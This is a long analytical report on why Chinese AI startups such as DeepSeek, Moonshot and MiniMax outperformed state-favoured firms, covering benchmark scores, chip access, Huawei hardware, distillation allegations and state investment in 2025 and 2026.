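The table gives each group's best-scoring model at four dates. Zhipu has its own row because by 2025 it counts as a state-favoured firm. The first column comes from an earlier run of Epoch AI's index and the others from a run in May 2026. The scores of models in the table that appear in both runs differ by less than two points.

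| Group | End of April 2025 | End of July 2025 | End of December 2025 | End of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State telecoms (China Telecom, China Mobile) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Other favoured firms (Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime, Huawei) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Large platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) | 139.4 (Qwen3-235B) | 145.8 (Qwen3-235B Thinking) | 145.8 (Qwen3-235B Thinking) | 150.2 (Qwen 3.6 Max preview) |
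| Zhipu | Not established | Not established | 144.6 (GLM-4.7) | 149.9 (GLM-5.1) |
| Other startups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax) | 139.3 (DeepSeek-R1) | 142.2 (DeepSeek-R1, May version) | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |

Alibaba and the startups were level in April 2025. Alibaba was ahead by almost four points in July, and the startups were slightly ahead by December. None of these differences is certain, because the estimates are imprecise. In April 2026, for example, the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159, and the ranges for the Qwen and GLM models overlapped with most of it.

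The choice of index matters at least as much as the choice of date. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B Thinking within a quarter of a point of each other, while Artificial Analysis had Kimi ten points ahead in November 2025. One likely reason is that the two indexes use different tests. Artificial Analysis noted that reasoning models had recently improved at long tasks that require tools, and an index that gives such tasks more weight will favour models trained for them. The claim that startups had overtaken Alibaba by the end of 2025 is therefore supported by Artificial Analysis's index but not by Epoch AI's.

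By autumn 2026 the startups' lead was clearer, though it came from a single company. In early November, Artificial Analysis published scores for several Chinese models in six professional fields. These scores are on a different scale from the Epoch index.

| Field | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 53 | 45 | 42 | 42 |
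| Strategy and operations | 58 | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| Law | 49 | 41 | 38 | 36 |
| Medicine and health | 52 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Engineering | 50 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
| Economics | 51 | 44 | 40 | 39 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Alibaba's model by 7 to 11 points in every field. The other two developers, both of which began as startups, were about level with Alibaba or slightly behind it. The comparison is a little unfair to Alibaba, whose model dated from early September, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It may also be unfair to DeepSeek, which uses the name Flash for its smaller and cheaper models.

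Alibaba responded within weeks, launching Qwen4-Max in mid-November. It said the model had outperformed both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in coding tests, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. These are the company's own results and cover only coding, so they cannot go in the table. If independent tests confirm these results, the leading Chinese developer will have changed again.

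Both tables also leave out much of what Chinese companies sell. The main Artificial Analysis index consists largely of English text tasks, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* notes that separate tests cover speech and other languages. That could hide strengths at iFlytek, whose main business is Chinese speech.

### What the model registry counts

Companies in China have to register AI tools that may have a significant effect on the public with the internet regulator, which publishes the list. Two researchers have used this list to measure the state's role in the industry.

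Trivium China counted 3,739 registered generative AI tools in April 2025 and found that about 834 of them, or 22%, belonged to organisations with ties to the state. The count is approximate and uses a broad definition of state ties, which includes universities' companies, state media and any company in which a state investment fund holds shares alongside private investors. Under that definition, even the Beijing government fund's small stake in Zhipu would qualify the company as state-tied. Huawei counts as private. Qian studied more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led both the development and the use of models since 2023. State organisations had become more active but remained secondary.

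Most of the state's models are built for specific tasks. PetroChina's Kunlun, which has 70 billion parameters, helps with geological and earthquake research. A company under the civil aviation authority built Qianran, which answers passengers' questions about tickets and helps airports predict crowds. State Grid's Guangming helps to manage the electricity network. Qian counted five medical assistants in use at public hospitals, seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks, and a model for civil engineers at Tongji University. These organisations hold data that nobody else has, such as records of power distribution across most of the country, so they may be the right ones to build such tools even if their general models are mediocre.

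State research institutes are more ambitious than state-owned enterprises, and Trivium China regards their work as much closer to the cutting edge. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had registered at least 30 tools by April 2025, including Zidong Taichu, a foundation model with its own research academy. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab had a general model with 200 billion parameters, though a model of that size can still perform badly.

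The number of tools a company has registered is a poor measure of how close it is to the frontier. In April 2025 Alibaba had 66 registered tools and DeepSeek had three. NetEase, a games and internet company with no leading language model, had 37. Large companies register many tools because they have many subsidiaries and apps. Alibaba's registered tools include a customer-service chatbot for one of its shopping sites and an algorithm that generates dance videos. A new version of a model usually needs no new entry, so DeepSeek could go from V3 to R1 without any change in the registry.

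The totals also depend on what the researcher counts. Trivium China counted tools and found 41 at China Mobile and 38 at China Telecom, while Qian counted models and found three and five. The two counts are consistent because a telecoms company can build dozens of products, such as a ringtone generator or a smart-home assistant, on a handful of models.

Local governments distort the numbers further by paying for registrations. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Officials then cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. Of the 3,739 tools, 971 had "large model" in their description, but Trivium China suspects that most were lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's or Meta's models. The registry also leaves out military work, companies' internal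 tools and products sold only abroad.

It is more useful as a rough guide to how many companies were trying. Trivium China estimates that about 650 had built tools other businesses could use, which it treats as a sign of more advanced work. It concludes that with so many competitors, DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". Certainly far fewer could afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but nobody has established how many did.

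### Did the startups win?

The government's chosen firms have had mixed results. Outsiders have beaten the state-owned enterprises and, for the most part, the specialists on the national team. But Alibaba, which the ministry chose in 2017, has had models at or near the top of the Chinese field since 2023.

Alibaba's official task was city management, so its success with Qwen came outside its assigned field and is unlikely to have resulted from the ministry's plan. But the cloud-computing division that had the government assignment later built the models, and work for cities may have brought it customers and experience. How much this mattered is unknown. Alibaba already had a very profitable business and could have paid for Qwen without help from any ministry.

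Zhipu began as a startup, and comparisons of Chinese AI companies usually treat it as one, but it already had state-backed investors before 2025. Sorting companies by state favour therefore gives different groups than sorting them by age. In the April 2026 scores, the top model came from Moonshot, for which this report has not established any state favour. The next two came from a company given a national title in 2017 and a startup with several city governments among its investors. Less than two points separated the three models.

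Many startups also failed to keep up. Chinese commentators used to call Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun the "six tigers". According to an overview on the blog youngju.dev (2026), 01.AI restructured in 2025 and Baichuan turned to healthcare. Both had models on the Artificial Analysis chart of leading Chinese developers. Qian adds that since early 2025, 01.AI has mainly used DeepSeek's technology to build systems for other companies. So two of the six best-known startups, which were among the most successful of a much larger group, stopped competing for the best general model within about two years. A comparison based only on DeepSeek and Moonshot would leave out the startups that fell behind, and would set the best of many startups against the best of a few chosen firms.

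Missing scores make the chosen firms harder to judge. A company may keep a weak model away from independent testers, but testers may also overlook a decent model because it is sold only in China or is hard to access from abroad. Baidu's good results on LMArena suggest that a missing score does not always mean a weak model.

Two state-owned enterprises turned to DeepSeek's models even though they had developed their own. State Grid had already registered its Guangming model when DeepSeek released R1, and it announced that it would use distillation from DeepSeek to improve Guangming. China Telecom had trained a trillion-parameter model but still offered DeepSeek's on its cloud. Customer demand or political enthusiasm for DeepSeek may partly explain these decisions. But both companies had good reason to promote their own models, so their decisions suggest that they thought DeepSeek's were better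 for at least some purposes.

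## What explains the success of China's AI startups?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have reached or come close to the top of the Chinese field, while the state telecoms companies and most of the national team have not. The three have also outlasted two other startups, 01.AI and Baichuan. A good explanation should account for both differences. For example, a large supply of engineering graduates may explain why China has strong models, but not why these three companies did better, since every Chinese AI company could hire those graduates.

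### Money and control

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) reports that the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would work on AGI, and created DeepSeek a month later. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Waves, 2023), an interview from that May, Liang said the fund had created a separate company because its language models had no direct connection with finance.

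Regulators may have pushed High-Flyer towards AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the fund suffered losses after regulatory crackdowns and turned to AI under further pressure. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Scanlon, 2025) argues that a 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced the change. But other trading funds faced the same rules, and none had built a comparable lab by the time R1 came out. High-Flyer already had the chips, the AI staff and a founder who wanted to build one.

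High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview Liang gave in July 2024, describes DeepSeek as the only one of seven leading Chinese startups that had raised no outside money and built no consumer apps. Most Chinese developers at the time copied the design of Meta's Llama models and concentrated on products. Liang thought this left them far behind. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to inefficient use of data.

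DeepSeek therefore spent months redesigning a basic part of the model. A language model writing an answer keeps a record of the earlier text to avoid processing it again, and this record takes up a lot of memory. DeepSeek's design, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version that needs 5–13% of the usual memory. A second technique runs only a small part of the model for each word. Together, the two techniques allowed DeepSeek to charge 1 yuan per million tokens (fragments of words) in May 2024, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. An investor who wanted revenue quickly might well have stopped the redesign early.

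Moonshot and MiniMax succeeded without such an owner. Both relied on money from venture capital firms and from Alibaba and Tencent, which were also building their own models. Alibaba reported paying about $800 million for some 36% of Moonshot in the year to March 2024. This resembles the outcome in Salant's model, in which an incumbent does better by buying into a stronger research team than by trying to outspend it. However, Baichuan also took money from Alibaba and Tencent but stopped competing to build the best general model, so the source of a startup's money is a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

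China Mobile and China Telecom also had plenty of patient money, so that was not enough by itself. They seem to have lacked an owner who wanted frontier research for its own sake and could judge it. Liang reads papers and writes code with the researchers, which must make it easier for him to back an odd idea or drop a bad one.

Relying on its own money also eventually limited DeepSeek. The Low Down translated part of an unofficial transcript of a 2026 investor meeting. In the transcript, which Liang has not confirmed, he says DeepSeek could not afford as much expert-labelled training data as American labs. He also says the main bottleneck was time, and that more money would not have sped up the work. DeepSeek nevertheless took outside investment that year.

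### Who had Nvidia chips?

High-Flyer's early purchases mattered because the United States restricted exports of the A100, then one of Nvidia's best AI chips, in October 2022. Scanlon reports that DeepSeek secured 10,000 of them in 2021. According to ChinaTalk, no other Chinese company outside the large technology groups had that many. DeepSeek later added H800s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, before the United States banned those too in October 2023. The chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of a newer generation, though the company acknowledged only the A100s.

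These chips gave DeepSeek an advantage over other startups, but not over Alibaba or ByteDance, and they do not explain MiniMax's results. The World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* reports that MiniMax trained its M1 model on only 512 H800s. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it suggests that a startup could build a competitive model with a modest number of chips.

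American trade restrictions put some state-favoured firms at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts a company's access to American technology. It added iFlytek and SenseTime that October over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Official support for SenseTime included access to surveillance systems, so the kind of work that won it favour in China also led to its losing access to the best foreign chips. Zhipu was added to the list in January 2025. DeepSeek and Moonshot, by contrast, could buy the chips that Nvidia designed for China for as long as the United States allowed their sale.

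Startups may also have found ways around the rules. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports a July 2026 White House allegation that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses leaked minutes of the investor meeting, quotes Liang saying DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If both accounts are right, part of the startups' success came from access to chips that a state-owned enterprise might have found too risky to seek.

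### The cost of using Huawei's chips

The clearest case of the state hindering a startup came after DeepSeek released R1. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed sources, that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers, but the team still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

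Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) adds that these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they are not independent evidence. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek trailed Alibaba in July 2025 and caught up only by December. The failed attempt may explain some of that gap, but nobody outside the company knows how good R2 would have been.

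iFlytek had no such way back. It has worked with Huawei since 2023 to train its Spark models on Ascend chips, and Huawei trains its own Pangu models on them. This may be one reason why neither company has led the Chinese field.

Zhipu's GLM-5 is the main counter-example. Press reports said the model, released in February 2026, was trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Its successor, GLM-5.1, was within two points of the best Chinese model that April. If the reports are right, using Huawei's chips no longer prevented a developer from building one of China's best models by early 2026. But companies have a commercial and political interest in such announcements, and "trained on Ascend" can mean anything from the whole training run to only its last stage. CnTechPost's *Huawei's 2025 revenue exceeds $127.6 billion* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that developers had done the first and largest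 stage of training for 43 leading models on Ascend. The figure shows that such training is possible, but it doesn't measure how good the models were or how much longer the work took.

DeepSeek has gradually moved towards Huawei. It adapted its V4 models, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Baptista reports that, according to Huawei, its chips were used for part of the training of the smaller version, V4-Flash. *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, in The Business Times, cites two people in the chip industry who said DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training. Both statements can be true if Huawei's share of the training was small.

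*Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that in June a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend chips for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training on text. The two companies then worked together on programming tools (NDTV Profit, *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*). On 1 December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend, which other developers can use free of charge, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026). DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be a harder test of Huawei's chips, because the company plans to use them as its main training hardware, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

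Huawei may still struggle to make enough AI chips even if they work well. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte of that memory, and this ratio should rise to nine by 2028. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's memory supply can support roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

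| Company | Nvidia chips | Huawei Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10,000 A100s from 2021, later H800s, per Scanlon | Failed training attempt in 2025, per The Decoder; 16,000 newer chips allocated by mid-2026, per ChinaTalk |
| Moonshot | Alleged use of GB300s, partly in Thailand, per TechCentral | Not established |
| MiniMax | 512 H800s for its M1 model, per World Economic Forum | Not established |
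| Zhipu | On the Entity List since January 2025 | GLM-5 reportedly trained wholly on Ascend |
| Large platforms | Some had at least 10,000 A100s by 2023, per ChinaTalk | Larger allocations than DeepSeek's, per ChinaTalk |
| iFlytek and Huawei | On the Entity List since 2019 | Main training chips |
| China Mobile | About two-thirds of the chips at one large centre were foreign | Not established; a third of the centre's chips were Chinese |

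### People and organisation

Liang attributes DeepSeek's success to how it hires and organises people. He told Waves in 2024 that Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for innovation. DeepSeek's staff were mostly new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned from abroad.

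The company had no departments or fixed roles, and any researcher could use the training chips without asking for approval. Managers assigned people and computing power to an idea only once it looked promising. Multi-head latent attention began this way, when a young researcher studied how earlier designs had evolved and decided to try an alternative. This fits Henderson and Clark's argument, since a company without separate departments has fewer habits to unlearn when a design changes.

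By 2026 DeepSeek was much better known, but Liang described the same culture. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) reports that employees had no performance targets, rarely worked overtime and could spend half their time as they liked. Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, have relied on "996", or working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

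This account warrants caution. It comes almost entirely from a founder speaking to journalists, staff and investors, and founders of relaxed labs that failed don't get interviewed. Liang also told the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which is hard to reconcile with researchers exploring freely. And Alibaba's models have been about as good as DeepSeek's for most of the period since R1, even though Alibaba is a large company whose staff work long hours.

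The other startups do not fit the pattern of young, wholly local teams very well. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in the United States. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gained experience as a vice-president of SenseTime, a member of the national team that MiniMax later overtook. The startups were all founded by researchers, but so was Zhipu, which counts as state-favoured by 2025.

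### What the state provided

The World Economic Forum article argues that China's success should have surprised nobody, because the government had spent years preparing for it through its 2017 AI plan, investment in technical education and state-backed funds. Scanlon makes the same argument about DeepSeek. The opposing view is that private companies succeeded despite the state, which cracked down on hedge funds, steered DeepSeek towards chips that did not work well enough and backed other firms.

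The case that public investment helped China's AI startups is strongest at Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute that the science ministry and the city government set up in 2018. In 2021 the academy released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, more than a year before ChatGPT. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, also helped found Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on the project before starting Moonshot. Zhipu has kept its link to the university, and *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lists Tang and several other Tsinghua professors as advisers.

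The academy gave researchers experience training very large models when few Chinese investors would have paid for it. The Carnegie Endowment points out that policymakers did not see the potential of generative AI before 2020. It seems that officials funded AI research in general and the researchers chose to work on language models. If so, the state helped by funding capable people and letting them choose what to build.

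The World Economic Forum article says that Baichuan, like Zhipu, came directly out of a university lab, but this is doubtful because its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had spent years running the search company Sogou. DeepSeek's connection with public research is also looser than Zhipu's. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, which Scanlon describes as the second-largest recipient of funding from a national research programme that has given out $3 billion for AI. But graduates of these universities also went to Baidu, Huawei and the telecoms operators.

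Direct state help for DeepSeek looks small. In December 2023 the authorities in Zhejiang province named it a "national high-tech enterprise", a status that brings lower taxes and access to subsidies and research grants. More than 400,000 Chinese companies held that status at the time, so it is weak evidence that the state had singled DeepSeek out. Scanlon also cites a meeting between Liang and Premier Li Qiang as proof of the company's political importance, and dates it to early 2024. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* dates the meeting to January 2025, the month R1 came out. If the later date is right, the invitation cannot have helped DeepSeek build the model.

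Compute vouchers cannot have made much difference to DeepSeek either. Scanlon found that at least 17 provinces had promised vouchers worth up to about $300,000 per company. At a rough price of $10,000 each, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s would have cost $100 million, more than 300 times the value of the largest voucher. Vouchers also reduce the cost of renting computing time, but DeepSeek had its own chips.

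The help could be worth more to a startup that rents its chips. American Affairs reports that vouchers typically cover 30–60% of the bill and that Hangzhou has offered a single voucher worth as much as $1.1 million. Beijing pays back 40% of the cost of Chinese computing power and 30% for foreign computing power, so the subsidy also steers firms towards Chinese chips. Hangzhou pays companies 1 million yuan for publishing a model openly and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. These sums could keep a small company going for a while, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model.

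State funds are larger. According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised by @IT, China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through instruments including a national fund of about $8 billion. The analysis dates from September 2026, when these companies had already succeeded. In the transcript of the investor meeting, Liang says that "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since Liang was probably reassuring investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully.

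The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Public money helped train the researchers and supported the research that led to Zhipu. This funding helps explain why China has several strong AI developers when most countries have none, but not why DeepSeek did better than China Telecom, which could hire from the same universities and had far more help from the state.

### Distillation

American companies and officials say the startups advanced quickly through distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. Those answers are especially useful if they include the model's reasoning, which shows how to reach the result. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to build competing models this way.

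OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic linked about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

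In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. The Information, a technology publication, later reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra.

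Moonshot denies this and attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports that the ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. In September the ministry added that distillation was a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

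Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and they have not published the account records or server logs that would let outsiders check their claims. But they can see who uses their models, and both have separately pointed to Moonshot. It seems likely that some large-scale distillation took place, though this doesn't establish how much it contributed to the startups' success.

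If each of Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not have replaced the main stage of training, which takes most of the computing power, but it could have mattered a great deal in post-training, where developers use far less data. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models in 2025, about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of Moonshot's alleged total, were enough to improve their reasoning greatly.

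Distillation could also save a startup from paying experts to write and check examples, the expense Liang complained about. If half of DeepSeek's core researchers really were labelling data in 2026, the company was not getting all it needed from American models. Some of the startups' achievements cannot have come from distillation. DeepSeek could not have learned from a model's answers how that model stores text in memory, so it had to work out its own cheaper design by other means.

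If Chinese labs kept progressing after Anthropic introduced its new defences, that would prove little about whether their models had depended on Claude. By Anthropic's early estimate, the defences reduced the amount of data that distillers could collect by 90–99%, which should have slowed any lab that depended on Claude. But the labs reportedly turned to OpenAI's models instead.

Distillation may therefore partly explain how the startups stayed close to American models. It does less to explain why they did better than China's chosen firms, which could use the same method. State Grid planned to use it openly, with DeepSeek's model as the teacher.

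## What changes when the state invests in a startup that has already succeeded?

DeepSeek had no confirmed state shareholder when it released R1 in January 2025, and it took its first outside money 17 months later. By then investors were competing to invest. In April 2026 the company was discussing raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside investors.

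High-Flyer had paid for everything at DeepSeek until then. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek wanted the money because it needed to keep its researchers, whom rival startups were tempting away with stock options and high valuations. An outside round puts a price on a company's shares, which makes them more useful for paying staff.

### The terms of the June round

Commercial investors had to invest in DeepSeek through a partnership that Liang manages. They gave up voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. TrendForce (2026) puts the fund's contribution at 1 billion yuan, or about 2% of the round.

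These terms come from a single report by The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal, and Reuters could not verify them, according to The Standard. A stock-exchange filing supports the price, however. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reports that a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan (the $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars). At the same price, the state fund's 1 billion yuan would have bought about 0.3% of the company.

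The state's part was smaller than the press had expected. In May, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described talks for the government's main semiconductor fund to lead the investment, and concluded that DeepSeek was becoming a state-backed national champion.

### What a 0.3% stake can control

Under Chinese company law, a simple majority decides most shareholder votes, but a few major decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, need two-thirds. A shareholder therefore needs more than a third of the votes to block anything. The Next Web reports that Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, before the round. He would still have had about 78% after it, without counting the partnership's other investors. The state fund therefore cannot outvote him on anything, including whether DeepSeek keeps pursuing AGI. Liang repeatedly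 told investors he remained committed to that goal, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

A direct shareholder has the right to attend shareholder meetings and ask to see the accounts, while an investor in the partnership has to rely on what Liang chooses to pass on. The fund's freedom to sell may also give it some influence, because a sale by the state would worry commercial investors who could not sell too. A separate agreement could give the fund a veto, as special management shares sometimes do, but there are no reports of such an agreement.

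The state needs shareholder votes less than other investors do, because its regulators can give orders to companies it has no stake in. Its stake may matter more as a signal. The Next Web notes that state investors usually bring access to state customers and some regulatory protection, and may in return expect a company to follow content rules and prioritise domestic customers.

So far the protection looks limited. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By then the national fund had reportedly invested in both companies.

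### State-owned companies join in October

DeepSeek raised money again in October, and this time the state's share was much larger. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says nearly 30 investors put in 105.5 billion yuan, about 27% of it from state-owned investors. The national fund added another 1 billion yuan, but most of the state's money came from companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the broker Citic Securities, which invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* also lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions as participants.

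Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) uses company registration records to show how investors hold their shares. Most of them own part of an investment partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after the round. China Mobile contributed about 7.7% of the partnership's money, giving it an indirect stake of roughly 1.3% in DeepSeek. Together, all the state-owned investors from the two rounds would have about 5%.

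This is still far from control. If Liang invested nothing in October, he would hold about 64% of the company. The June partnership's votes would bring him to about 71%, enough to pass any resolution even if he does not also manage the October partnership.

By October, DeepSeek met the first test of state favour because the state owned shares in it. The state-owned companies avoided backing a weak lab by waiting for DeepSeek to prove itself, but they paid about 45% more per share than the June investors had. China Mobile and China Telecom, which had also spent years developing their own models, now own small stakes in a stronger developer.

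### The national fund's other investments

The national fund dates from early 2025. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that its initial 60 billion yuan came from the third phase of the semiconductor fund, usually called the Big Fund. The national fund can invest in anything from chip design to AI applications. Its 2 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek is about 3% of its initial capital.

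In July 2026 the fund invested in Moonshot. KrASIA, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the fund was among the lead investors in a round that raised $3.5 billion at a $35 billion valuation. Exame's *Moonshot AI atinge avaliação de US$ 35 bilhões após nova rodada* (2026) gives the same account. Neither article says how much the fund paid or whether it received voting rights.

In August the national AI fund bought into Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. This is the best documented of the fund's stakes, because Kuaishou is listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose it. According to the summary of the filing in 每日经济新闻's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026), the fund paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% and received a right to sell its shares back. TechNode gives the same figures. An earlier agreement with Kling's investors, described in Yicai Global's *China’s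 Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI*, lets them demand their money back if Kling has not listed by the end of October 2031. Kuaishou keeps 52.45% of the votes, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou's Kling AI unit completes a near 20 billion yuan funding round*.

| Company | Date | Fund's investment | Approximate share bought | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | 1 billion yuan | 0.3% | Direct holding, votes, no lock-up |
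| Moonshot | July 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Kling | August 2026 | 1.4 billion yuan | 1.14% | Right to sell shares back |
| DeepSeek | October 2026 | 1 billion yuan | 0.2% | Not established |

The fund has bought small stakes in companies that private investors already wanted, which is nearly the opposite of a soft budget constraint. At Kling, the company may have to repay the state if things go badly.

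Moonshot had taken other state money a little earlier. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, reported in May that state funds from Beijing and Shanghai had become shareholders. 华尔街见闻's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值* lists China Mobile among the investors in that month's round. Fortune counts Moonshot's January 2026 round among those funded by government entities, but doesn't name the entities. If that is right, Moonshot already had some state backing when it released Kimi K2.6, the top Chinese model that April.

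The fund is part of a much wider rise in state investment. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited by Fortune.

### Controls on people, owners and exports

As state money arrived, Chinese officials also tightened their control over leading AI companies. These controls seem to depend on how important officials think a company is, rather than on whether the state owns a stake in it. Several came before the national fund invested in DeepSeek, and they also cover companies in which the fund has no reported stake, such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

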